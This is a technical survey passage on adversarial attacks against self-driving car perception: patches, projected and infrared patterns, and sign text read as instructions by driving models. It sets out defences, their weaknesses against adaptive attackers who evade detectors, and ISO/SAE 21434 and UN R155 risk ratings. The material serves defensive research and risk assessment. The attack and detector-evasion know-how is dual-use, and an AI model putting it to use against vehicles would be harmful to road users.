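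Tesla replied that the lane test was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be prepared to do so. In another test, the researchers switched on the windscreen wipers by showing an image on a television placed directly in front of the windscreen. Tesla said that drivers would not encounter this on the road. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post.

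Tesla's response to the lane test assumes the driver notices the error in time. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 34 metres in 2.5 seconds, the driver reaction time Zhou and colleagues used for cruise control. That is far enough to cross many intersections. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), the "dirty road" patches by Sato and colleagues can also make a car leave its lane within the driver's reaction time.

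The test is also too old to show how a current Tesla would behave. It used software from 2018, and Tesla has since moved to end-to-end models. The stickers might not affect such a model, or might affect it differently. The test also covered just one type of intersection. Tencent's team recommended that the car detect when a lane leads into oncoming traffic and not follow it, much as the route rules in TCP reject an implausible direction.

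### Malicious attacks on public roads

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, mostly on closed sites or in simulation. Their studies did not look for malicious attacks, so they do not show how often, if ever, someone has attacked a car's perception on a public road to cause harm. Tesla said in its 2019 reply that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in Tencent's report. That statement covers only that research, up to 2019, and depends on what Tesla was able to detect.

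The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm and near-harm from AI, includes Tencent's post about its Tesla tests, which were a research demonstration. Counting such entries as attacks would exaggerate the threat.

Pranks and obstruction can stop a car without causing a perception error. If someone puts a traffic cone on the bonnet of a robotaxi or stands in front of it, the car may stop because it has correctly detected a real object. The person is exploiting the car's caution. A printed stop sign on a T-shirt is harder to classify, because the detector correctly identifies a stop sign in the image but mistakenly treats it as an instruction to traffic. Whether this is a prank or an attack depends on the wearer's intent, which cannot be determined from a record of the car's behaviour.

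A real attack could easily go unrecorded. Detectors miss unaltered signs too, so an attack that hides a sign may look like an ordinary failure. If the driver brakes in time, there is usually nothing to report. If the car crashes, its list of detected objects will not contain the sign, and an investigator would need the original camera images to see the pattern. The attacker may have removed the sticker or switched off the lamp by then.

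The manufacturer or operator usually holds the images and software needed to reproduce the error. An investigator who obtained both would still have to show that the pattern caused the error and that someone placed it there deliberately. One way to test whether the pattern caused the error would be to run the images through the same software with and without the pattern.

A sticker that fooled every passing robotaxi would cause repeated errors at one place, which an operator could notice by comparing records from its fleet. A light aimed at a single car, or a patch that affects only one model of owner-driven car, would not produce such a cluster of errors. The lack of a confirmed case would therefore be better evidence against widespread attacks with fixed patterns than against rare attacks on individual cars.

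## Defences and the time they take

A defence can change the model, the image before it reaches the model, the camera, or what the car does with the model's answer. A published defence usually works against the patterns its designers tried. An adaptive attack is a harder test, because the attacker knows the defence and includes it in the computation. If a detector gives each image x' a suspicion score d(x'), the attacker can minimize

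L(x') + λ · d(x')

where L is the loss for the intended error and λ sets how strongly the search favours patterns that the detector accepts. The pattern then has to mislead the model and escape the detector at the same time. Fewer patterns can do both, and with a good defence none of them is strong enough to use on a road.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. In a common version, the software computes a quick attack on each training image and minimizes

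L(x) + w · L(x + ε · sign(∇L(x)))

Here L is the training loss, which is low when the model gives the right label. A step of size ε along the sign of the gradient of L makes the image harder to label, and w is the weight given to these harder images. Training takes longer because each update needs at least one extra forward and backward pass through the network, but the finished model runs just as fast. The method depends on the attacks used in training resembling the ones on the road.

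*SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) retrained two sign classifiers in this way and tested them on videos of stop signs with its patterns projected onto them. The table gives the share of frames in which each classifier failed to recognize the sign, before and after retraining.

| Light on the sign | Classifier for German signs | Classifier for American signs |
|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% → 20.2% | 100% → 0.1% |
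| 180 lux | 90.5% → 23.6% | 100% → 0.9% |
| 300 lux | 56.5% → 48.2% | 99.8% → 0.0% |
| 440 lux | 56.3% → 40.2% | 98.4% → 0.6% |
| 600 lux | 12.8% → 10.9% | 69.1% → 0.0% |

Retraining almost eliminated the attack on one classifier but left the other vulnerable in nearly half the frames at 300 lux. Lovisotto and colleagues also point out that they did not test an adaptive attacker. They computed the patterns on the original models, and a new pattern computed on the retrained model might work better.

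After retraining, accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 98.47% to 98.08% for the German classifier and from 95.90% to 95.55% for the American one. The German classifier's loss amounts to 39 more errors in every 10,000 clean images. At 120 lux, retraining prevents about 80 errors in every 100 attacked images, so it reduces the total number of errors only if an attacker has altered more than about one image in 200. This count treats all errors as equally harmful, although an attacker would choose a junction where the error is dangerous. The drop in accuracy could also come partly from chance variation between training runs.

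Adversarial training did less against near-infrared patterns. Zimmer and colleagues found that it reduced how often the patterns caused any wrong label from 95.2% to 62.9%, with almost no loss of normal accuracy. The training images may have prepared the model poorly because they came from a quick gradient attack, which changes every pixel a little, whereas the infrared lamp changes large parts of the sign a lot.

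Smoothing the image before classification needs no retraining. In the same test, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours reduced the attack's success rate to 61.8%, but also lowered accuracy without an attack from 98.8% to 96.6%. Random resizing and padding failed against the projector. At 300 lux, they raised the attack's success rate on the German classifier from 56.5% to 86.8%, because the classifier was less accurate on the altered images. The attackers had already averaged over random changes of this kind when they computed the pattern.

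### Finding a patch and covering it

SentiNet, a detector that Chou and colleagues published in 2020, finds the part of an image that most influences the model's output and copies it onto other images. If the copied part changes their labels too, it is probably a patch, because an ordinary piece of a stop sign would not have this effect. SentiNet is designed for patterns confined to a small area, but a projection covers the whole sign. Lovisotto and colleagues found that their projected patterns passed SentiNet in over 95% of frames without being adapted to it.

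Other defences find the patch and cover it before the image reaches the model. SAC does this with a network trained on noise-like patches. In tests reported in *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024), SAC found all the noise-like patches, but for five of the six natural-looking designs it found almost none. The paper's own method, also called PAD, needs no examples of patches and uses two general clues instead.

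One clue is that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. PAD measures this by the mutual information between neighbouring areas A and B of the image:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the pixels in A, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. If every pixel is black or white with equal probability and A always matches B, the mutual information is 1 bit per pixel. If A and B are independent, it is zero. Seeing a piece of road helps one predict the road beside it, but helps very little in predicting a poster.

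PAD's other clue is image quality. It compresses the image again at several quality settings and measures how much each pixel changes. A patch from a different source usually changes by a different amount from the rest of the picture. PAD combines the two clues into a map of suspicious areas, uses the segmentation model SAM to find exact outlines, and fills the shapes that match those areas with black.

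Jing and colleagues tested PAD mainly on photographs of pedestrians. On clean images, PAD changed average precision by less than half a percentage point for all three detectors in their main comparison. Against the six natural-looking patches on YOLOv5s, it raised average precision from 30–38% to 42–79%, still well below the 96% for clean images. In a public collection of photographed, printed patches designed to create false objects, PAD reduced their success rate to 2.27%.

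Guo and colleagues tested five defences against PhysPatch, their method for making a model report a nonexistent stop sign, and against the rival FOA-Attack. These are the success rates on GPT-4o.

| Defence | PhysPatch | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 34.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 38.5% | 32.1% |
| DISCO (reconstructs a clean image) | 35.2% | 28.0% |
| JPEG compression | 33.9% | 27.4% |
| SAC | 33.3% | 27.3% |
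| PAD | 16.8% | 6.7% |

PAD stopped more than half of the successful PhysPatch attacks, and the other defences stopped few. But the test may favour PAD because software inserted the patches into finished photographs. Jing and colleagues themselves expect the quality clue to weaken when a camera photographs a printed patch together with the street, because both then go through the same lens and compression.

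PAD also did well against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark of patch defences, these attacks bypassed SAC easily but left PAD largely unaffected. Among defences that use image-generating models, DIFFender resisted better than NutNet because its random steps made the attack harder to train. According to the paper, the stronger defences hold up because a patch loses much of its effect when the attacker suppresses the general properties that give it away. These results are good evidence for PAD, although a different adaptive attack might still succeed.

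Using PAD in a car would raise problems that tests with pedestrians don't show. Like a patch, a real traffic sign has little to do with the trees behind it, so a system that relied mostly on this clue could cover genuine signs. Removing a patch from a sign leaves a black area, and large black squares alone lowered the detector's confidence in D'Urso and colleagues' model-car test. SAM also takes time to run, and the main comparison by Jing and colleagues covers accuracy, not speed.

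### Guarantees for patches of limited size

A certified defence has a proof that no pattern within stated limits can change the answer, even if the attacker designs it with the defence in mind. PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, achieves this for image classifiers by covering parts of the image with masks. The masks are large enough, and their positions close enough together, that at least one must cover the whole patch, wherever it is.

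The proof applies to images that the model would label correctly under every possible pair of masks when there is no patch. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image. If the first mask covers the patch, the label is correct and stays correct whichever second mask the software adds. If the first mask misses the patch, the label may be wrong, but adding the mask that covers the patch corrects it. The software can therefore find the correct label by looking for one that no second mask changes.

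Running the model many times causes a delay. With 36 mask positions and a model that takes 10 milliseconds per image, checking each position once takes 360 milliseconds unless the computer processes several masked images at the same time. A camera that takes 20 images a second would deliver seven more in that time.

Traffic signs often don't meet the condition in the proof. If a mask covers the first digit of an 80 km/h sign, neither a person nor a model can tell what the speed limit is. Zimmer and colleagues give this as one reason PatchCleanser would not stop their attack. The other reason is that the infrared pattern covers the entire sign, so a mask that removed the pattern would also remove the sign.

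An attacker can also exceed a certified defence's limits by using more than one patch. ObjectSeeker is a certified defence for object detectors. Its guarantee covers only hiding attacks, and only when at least one of its ways of dividing the image leaves a part with no patch pixels. Jing and colleagues tested it on images with a patch on nearly every visible pedestrian. For one patch design on Faster R-CNN, average precision was 47.7% without a defence and 38.5% with ObjectSeeker. The guarantee never covered such images, so this result does not disprove it, but an attacker on the road can use more patches than it allows for.

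### Counting shapes in a sign

Zimmer and colleagues designed a detector for their own infrared patterns. It uses SAM to divide the image of a sign into separate shapes and raises an alarm if there are too many. An ordinary sign has few shapes, but the small infrared squares add many more.

They report an F1 score of up to 99%. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of attacks that raise an alarm:

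F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With a stationary camera, the detector raised no false alarms on clean signs and missed about 2% of attacked ones. In images from a moving car, it missed 25.3% of attacks and F1 fell to 85%. The best threshold also fell, from 22 shapes to 9, because small details disappear when a sign is far away. Zimmer and colleagues chose the thresholds using images from the same experiments they report results on, so the detector may score lower on new roads.

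F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test. The images from the moving car included 1,158 attacked signs and only 476 clean ones. The detector raised a false alarm on about 3.4% of the clean images. If one sign image in 10,000 showed an attack, F1 would be below 1%, and there would be about 450 false alarms for each attack detected, too many for a car to brake or ignore the sign every time.

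Processing time would be another problem. Zimmer and colleagues estimate that repeating the full test takes 48 hours without a graphics processor, or about 83 seconds for each of the 2,088 images. A graphics processor would be much faster, but at 20 images a second the car has only 50 milliseconds for each.

The published tests of the detector did not include an attacker who adapts to it. Such an attacker could add the number of shapes to the loss, so that the search favours fewer squares or squares that touch. This restriction might weaken the attack considerably, since the attack can change only the arrangement of squares, but the published results are not enough to tell.

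### Consistency over time and between sensors

A driving system can also check whether successive images agree. Real objects move smoothly and keep their labels, while a weak pattern may make a label flicker. Waiting for ten images at 20 a second causes a delay of half a second, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels almost 7 metres.

An attacker can defeat this consistency check by making the error last. In one of the drives by Zimmer and colleagues, the model gave the attacker's chosen label in all but one of 163 frames. The check would have been more likely to flag the real sign's brief appearance than the false label. Some checks also compare an object's behaviour with that of its neighbours. They can expose a supposed pedestrian that moves like a car, but they are little help with signs, which stand still and don't interact with anything.

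Several cameras with overlapping views can provide another check. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector, AD², for end-to-end driving systems. A small neural network checks images from three cameras at two successive moments for disagreement between the views and over time. The detector works outside the driving model, so a developer doesn't need to change the model or read its internal signals.

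Sahu and colleagues tested AD² in the simulator CARLA against three attacks: blur from sound that disturbs the camera's stabilization, false objects added to the digital image, and coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference. Continuous blur reduced the driving score of the agent Transfuser from 100 to 0.13 on the test route. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic offences. AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics processor.

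The perfect score covers only attacks that AD² was trained on, none of which used a printed patch. Two other methods in the comparison learned only what normal images look like. They detected the blur but could not distinguish the false objects or the stripes from clean images. AD² may therefore have learned to recognize these three attacks rather than inconsistency in general. A printed patch is a real object that looks consistent from every camera and at every moment, so a check for inconsistency has less to detect.

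The test was also too small to show that false alarms would be rare enough on the road. It included 1,780 clean samples, and even if they were independent, zero false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%. At 20 checks a second, that rate would mean one false alarm every 30 seconds.

Sahu and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. They argue that adapting an attack to evade it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. This is plausible for attacks that use those signals, but not for attacks that change the digital image. They suggest that an alarm could trigger a safe stop, but did not test this. Such a response would let an attacker strand the car by setting off the alarm.

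In the same study, the agent Interfuser, which has a safety controller that restricts its driving, generally resisted the attacks better than Transfuser. Without any attack, however, it completed only 74% of the route because its caution made it drive slowly and stop when it didn't need to. The comparison covers only one route.

Comparing different kinds of sensor works as a defence only if the attacker can't deceive all of them at once. The comparison adds little for checking the wording of signs, and an attacker who knows this can target the camera alone.

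### Optical filters and limits on written text

A filter that blocks infrared light stops every near-infrared pattern. It would also stop the laser attack in Takami Sato and colleagues' *Invisible Reflections Leveraging Infrared Laser Reflections to Target Traffic Sign Perception*, because that attack relies on cameras without such filters. The filter adds no computing delay, but it makes the camera less sensitive at night. An attacker would have to switch to visible light, which people can notice, or to a printed pattern.

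Installing filters in cars already on the road would mean modifying several cameras in each car. Protecting the signs would avoid this, so Zimmer and colleagues tried covering a sign with infrared-absorbing film. The film made the sign harder for the camera to recognize in ordinary daylight.

Attackers can more easily avoid narrow defences by changing equipment. For example, Zimmer and colleagues describe a published method that detects infrared lasers by the grainy speckle in their reflections. Their own lamp isn't a laser, so it produces no strong speckle.

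Models that read text need a different kind of restriction. Burbano and colleagues showed with CHAI that a sign with a few words can act as an instruction to a driving model. A designer could require a separate detector to recognize an official sign, of the right shape and in a plausible place, before its text can affect the driving. This assumes that official signs are hard to imitate, and an attacker could get around it by printing the words on a convincing copy. The car would also ignore a handwritten detour notice or a police officer's board.

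Another possible rule would let text make the car slow down or stop, but never let it cancel a reason to stop. A "Proceed" sign would then have no effect while a pedestrian was crossing, whatever its language or colour. A false "Road closed" sign would still stop the car, so the rule protects against collisions better than against obstruction. None of the studies discussed here measured the effect of either rule in a driving system.

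### How long the defender takes

A manufacturer's response to a new attack takes

time to notice + reproduce + retrain + test + approve + update

The studies discussed here don't measure how long these steps take a manufacturer. Noticing an attack may take the longest, because a successful one can look like an ordinary error. Reproducing it requires the original camera images or the pattern itself. Retraining is mostly computation, but the manufacturer then has to show that the new model hasn't become worse at anything else. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than one sign in 10,000, the manufacturer has to test it on about 30,000 independent signs without a miss. Software can replay recorded signs quickly, but the recordings can't show how the car's new behaviour would change what happens next.

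After 18 months of research, the security company McAfee found that a single strip of tape on a 35 mph sign could make the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Tesla models read the limit as 85. When a particular cruise-control function was on, the car began to accelerate, and the testers braked before it reached 85 mph. McAfee informed Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Both companies welcomed the research, but neither had announced a plan to fix the existing cameras when McAfee published its findings.

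Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled the problem. McAfee tested a 2020 car with the latest version and could not reproduce the error, though it called this testing very limited. The protection therefore came with new hardware, and owners of older cars had no date for a fix and could be without one for the life of the car.

Some defences don't need a new perception model. A road crew can remove a sticker, and a robotaxi operator could correct the map or reroute its fleet while engineers investigate. These measures protect only the affected place, but they could take effect much sooner than a software update.

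### Whether the attacker is always faster

PhysPatch computes a pattern in 152 seconds, and no manufacturer could retrain, test and distribute a model in that time. But computing the pattern is only one step of an attack, and McAfee's team needed 18 months for its whole project. The defender's disadvantage is greater once a pattern works, because an attacker can copy a strip of tape in seconds, while the defender has to protect every vulnerable car.

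Regular updates can reduce this advantage if they break old patterns. Suppose a manufacturer updates its model every U days, each update breaks the current pattern, and the attacker needs T days to make a new one. The attacker then has a working pattern for a share of the time equal to

1 − T/U

as long as T is less than U. With monthly updates and five days of work, the share is 83%. If the work takes longer than a month, the attacker never catches up. The rough estimate of ten hours for five rounds of computing, printing and testing would give the attacker almost 99%, but it leaves out the time needed to obtain a suitable model.

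Whether a model update stops an attack pattern from working depends on what the update changes. The projected pattern that Lovisotto and colleagues computed for the American sign classifier worked at 120 lux in every frame before adversarial training and in almost none afterwards. But JackZebra's patches kept much of their effect on other versions of the driving model TCP, including one with further training. A manufacturer can't assume that a routine update removes the threat, but could test known patterns against each new model before releasing it.

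A defence that blocks a whole class of patterns helps the defender more than a faster update does. If a car's cameras have infrared filters, for example, an attacker can't get around them by computing a new infrared pattern. Manufacturers can fairly easily build filters into new cars, but they can't add them to old ones with an over-the-air update.

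## How security engineering and law treat perception inputs

A manufacturer deciding whether to fit infrared filters has to weigh infrared attacks against many other threats, and ordinary safety testing is a poor guide because it measures only accidental failures. Engineers can instead treat signs, road markings and the rest of the road scene as software companies treat data from the internet, as untrusted input that someone may have arranged to cause an error. They then have to work out, while designing the car, who might want to cause such errors and how. After the car is sold, they have to look for evidence of attacks, respond to researchers' reports and send out updates.

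Manufacturers widely use the standard ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, for security engineering. It covers the cybersecurity of a vehicle's electronics from initial design to disposal.

### The steps of a threat analysis

The core of the standard is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes step by step. For a stop sign, the asset is the car's detection of the sign, and the property to protect is the detection's integrity. The damage scenario is that the car enters the junction without stopping and hits someone. Engineers rate the impact from negligible to severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The threat scenario is that the detection loses its integrity. An attack path is one way to cause this, such as computing a patch, printing it and sticking it on the sign.

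Each attack path gets a feasibility rating from very low to high. Impact and feasibility together determine a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer then avoids, reduces, shares or accepts the risk.

An analyst can overlook attacks that use traffic signs before rating any risks. *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Xie and Wang, 2026) treats a function as relevant if it runs on the car's electronics and also affects driving safety, collects personal data or needs a network. Stop-sign detection qualifies because it affects safety. But the paper's search for attack paths starts from a list of interfaces such as the diagnostic socket, Bluetooth, USB and the mobile network. The list leaves out the camera, understandably, since the paper's example is a Bluetooth key. An analyst who reused the list for traffic-sign detection would miss an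 attack that puts a sticker on a sign.

### Two worked ratings

The standard doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility. Its Annex G offers three example methods, and the most detailed one adds points for the effort an attack requires, without using probabilities. These are the values as Breier and Hou give them.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
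| Specialist expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A sum of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

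Suppose an attacker computes a patch on a published surrogate model, prints it and sticks it on a sign. The work takes up to a week (1 point) and the skills of a proficient practitioner (3). The attacker uses only public information (0), has an easy window of opportunity (1) and needs nothing beyond a computer and a printer (0):

1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, high feasibility

Another attacker can succeed only with the manufacturer's confidential model. Suppose this takes up to a month (4), an expert (6), confidential knowledge (7), a moderate window (4) and specialised equipment (4):

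4 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 25, very low feasibility

A sum of 25 is the lowest that counts as very low feasibility, so small changes to the factors change the category. Lowering any one factor by a single level gives 21 or 22, which is low, and lowering any two gives 17 to 19, which is medium. The category for the sum of 5 changes less easily. If the attacker needed a month and specialised equipment, the sum would be 12 and the feasibility would still be high.

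The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the row for a copied pattern. The last column assumes a severe impact.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from a published model | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | high | 5 |
| Same patch, two months of work | 17 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 21 | low | 3 |
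| Same patch, difficult window | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 | medium | 4 |
| Copy of a pattern known to work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | high | 5 |
| Patch from the confidential model | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 25 | very low | 2 |
| Same patch, after the model becomes public | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 | medium | 4 |

Time has the largest effect, because the score jumps from 4 to 17 once the work takes longer than a month. One extra day can therefore change the rating of the patch made with a published model from high to low. Elapsed time covers finding a weakness, developing the attack and applying it, so it corresponds to all the crafting time plus the time at the roadside. An analyst who entered only PhysPatch's 152 seconds of computing would understate the elapsed time.

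The rating of 5 also assumes that the patch works on the target. When Wang and colleagues tried transferred patterns on four production cars, most of the patterns failed. An attacker might have to rent a car of the right model and test many patterns. The rating would be high if this took three weeks and low if it took six, but nobody has published how long it takes.

### The inventor and the copier

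Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity in attacks on a car's chips. One of their examples uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a control unit's check of its software. Given unlimited access to the unit, the attack scores 27 for the first person to develop it, which is very low feasibility. It scores 11 for someone who follows the published procedure, which is high. Evaluators of smart cards rate developing an attack and repeating it separately, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not.

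Breier and Hou recommend rating the effort of a follower, someone who copies an existing attack, unless evidence shows that the preparatory work has to be repeated for each unit. Cars can stay in service for well over a decade, so followers have plenty of time to copy an attack. McAfee's 18-month project on the taped speed limit sign would score 19 points for its duration alone, but someone who copies the tape would score about 1.

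A PhysPatch pattern fits one surface under one lighting condition, so a later attacker has to compute a new pattern for a different street. The published software helps, but the attacker can't just copy an existing pattern.

### How the choice of method changes the rating

Published versions of the points table assign different points to the same amount of time. Breier and Hou give 4 points for up to one month, while Xie and Wang give 4 for up to three. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, give 1 point for a month, 4 for six months and 10 for three years. On their scale, the patch from the confidential model scores 22, which is low feasibility, and two months of work on a published model scores 8 in total, which is high feasibility. Breier and Hou's values are better supported, since ud din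 and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, also use 1 for a week and 4 for a month. Still, two manufacturers could both claim to follow the standard and rate the same patch two levels apart.

HEAVENS, an older method that many organisations still use, leaves out elapsed time and gives each of the other four factors 0 to 3 points. Under Röttgermann and colleagues' conversion, the patch made from a published model is again rated high (2 points), but the one made from the confidential model is rated low (7 points) instead of very low.

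Röttgermann and colleagues compared HEAVENS with the standard's method for all 256 combinations of the four shared factors and got the same rating in 189. The comparison is little help in judging whether time matters, because they had no independent values for time and set its score to half the sum of the four shared factors' scores. That assumption fits a copied pattern badly if the person copying it still needs expertise or equipment but hardly any time.

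The other two example methods in Annex G barely consider effort. One rates an attack by its route alone: high through a network, medium from an adjacent position, low with local access and very low with physical access. The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws:

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

V is the attack route, C the attack's complexity, P the privileges the attacker needs and U any action a user has to take. Breier and Hou show that an attack by a physical route, with V = 0.20, can never score above 0.91. Any score up to 1.05 is rated very low.

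It is unclear whether a patch attack takes a physical or an adjacent route, because the patch is a physical object but the attacker never touches the car. Under the route method, an analyst who calls the route physical has to rate the attack's feasibility very low, while one who calls it adjacent would rate it medium. The points method rated it high. With a severe impact, the risk value for the same patch is therefore 2, 4 or 5.

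Engineers disagree even when they use the same method. Röttgermann and colleagues expect experts to score the same factors differently, and note that a numerical system cannot remove this uncertainty. Breier and Hou cite a complaint from within the industry that analysts interpret the window of opportunity in very different ways. That factor is even harder to judge for perception attacks because the conditions they require vary. An attacker can easily find an opportunity to place a sticker on a quiet road, but an infrared lamp requires dusk and a hiding place, and a laser must stay aimed at a moving lens.

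### Feasibility is neither impact nor success

A feasible attack can be harmless. One formula in the standard calculates risk as

R = 1 + I · F

where I is a number for impact and F one for feasibility. In ud din and Ahmed's tables, a severe impact with high feasibility gives 5, and a negligible impact gives 1 however easy the attack is. A patch that removes a speed limit from the dashboard of a car whose driver controls the speed might have a negligible impact. The same patch could have a severe impact on a driverless taxi. The five feasibility scores would be identical in both cases, so the level of automation has to enter the analysis through the damage scenario.

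The points also have no separate term for how often an attack works. Breier and Hou account for unreliability through elapsed time, since an attacker who often fails needs more attempts. This makes sense in a laboratory, where the attacker can try again, but at a junction the car may just stop if the patch fails.

ud din and Ahmed show how much of a rating can depend on knowledge. Their simulated attack falsifies messages inside the car's network, so it is an intrusion and not a perception attack. The attacker records normal traffic on the network and fits a statistical model to it. They then falsify the car's reported position in its lane, gradually enough to look normal. The car ended up 1.25 metres from its intended path, in a lane that allowed 0.9. None of seven monitoring systems raised an alarm in more than 2.4% of samples.

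A comparison attack that used the confidential design data did no better than ud din and Ahmed's own attack. They scored the comparison attack 4 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 21, which is low feasibility, and their own 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8, which is high. Knowledge directly accounts for seven of the 13 points of difference.

The two patches are a close parallel, but in that experiment the attacker lost nothing by doing without the design data. A patch computed on a surrogate usually works less well than one computed on the target, so part of the reduction in effort comes with a lower chance of success, which the points do not measure.

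ud din and Ahmed criticise the standard for giving the same risk value to attacks that monitors catch and attacks they miss. They propose multiplying I · F by E, the share of attacked samples that the best monitor fails to flag. Zimmer and colleagues' detector for infrared patterns missed 25.3% of attacks from a moving car. With a severe impact and high feasibility, the risk value would fall from 5 to 1 + 2 · 2 · 0.253, or about 2. That reduction is too generous unless the car can also respond safely to an alarm. A car that detects a manipulated sign still has to know whether the sign says stop.

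Some researchers doubt that a single number can measure the effort an attack takes. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured an attack on a classifier for German road signs. Altering half of the classifier's training images cut its accuracy from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps, 1,037 seconds, 9% of a processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. The researchers found no consistent way to convert these measures into a common unit, so they reported them separately.

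The points method puts time, expertise, knowledge and equipment on a single scale by assigning points to each. Needing specialised equipment adds as many points as needing a month of work, and needing confidential knowledge adds slightly more than needing an expert. Manufacturers need a common scale to rank threats, but no measurements support these point values. The totals are useful for finding out which assumption a rating depends on, but much less useful for comparing attacks with close scores, such as 19 and 20.

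### What regulations require

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but it is backed by a binding rule, UN Regulation No. 155, which requires a certified cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment before a new type of vehicle can be approved. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the vehicle security company VicOne.

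The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A narrow reading would exclude a sticker attack, which leaves every component intact, but a broad reading would include it because the sticker makes a component produce a false output. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats, including interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and corresponding mitigations. That description of interference fits a laser aimed at a camera better than it fits a printed patch.

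Manufacturers must consider a threat even if the catalogue in Annex 5 of the regulation omits it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), a workshop with national authorities concluded that the regulation had had its main effect through the required threat analysis and that Annex 5 should not become a checklist. The UN working party responsible for the regulation noted these conclusions in September 2022. A supplement in force since January 2024 improved the catalogue's explanations and examples of spoofing threats. All 35 parties present voted for it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023).

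If a supplier's camera misreads a manipulated sign, the vehicle manufacturer is responsible for dealing with the problem. The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only manufacturers can obtain approval, and that they have to identify risks from suppliers and pass security requirements on to them.

It is less clear how long manufacturers' duties last. GlobalAutoRegs' *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production* records a question to the same UN working party about the legal basis for duties that continue after a model goes out of production, including those under UN R155. This is a practical problem for perception because an attack pattern may appear years after the last car of a model has left the factory.

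Safety standards cover the same errors when nobody causes them on purpose. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that performs poorly in low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so it applies to a worn stop sign, while ISO/SAE 21434 applies to a stop sign with an adversarial pattern, even though the camera may fail in the same way. If separate teams apply the two standards, each can assume the other has tested for altered signs. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on safety risks from errors and inadequate outputs of AI components in vehicles.

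Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. But Article 2 exempts vehicles under EU type approval from most of the Act, including this requirement. Article 15 can affect cars only indirectly, through new vehicle rules, because the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes them.

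In February 2021, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a report on AI in autonomous driving. Its examples included stickers on stop signs and paint on the road. The two bodies recommended assessing the security of AI models regularly throughout their life. UN R155 has since made risk assessment and monitoring compulsory, but it doesn't require sign detectors to pass a specific test against adversarial patterns.

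In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In its 2022 cybersecurity guidance, NHTSA asks them to consider manipulated sensor signals, such as altered road signs, blinded cameras and inputs that cause false detections in machine learning. The guidance describes the problem more precisely than UN R155 does, but it is voluntary. China's mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like UN R155, it requires a cybersecurity management system, and its technical requirements focus on external connections, communications, software updates and data.

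### Whether this is a cybersecurity problem

Sceptics point out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can unscrew the sign, and that anyone who wants to blind a camera can throw paint at it. Neither takes a graphics processor. Breier and Hou's paper contains a precise form of this argument, developed for attacks on chips. An attack path P' dominates a path P if

C(P') ⊇ C(P) and v(P') ≤ v(P) for every factor

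For each path, C is the set of damage scenarios it can cause, and v is the list of its five effort levels. A threat scenario takes the rating of its most feasible path, so a dominated path cannot raise the risk while the easier path that dominates it exists.

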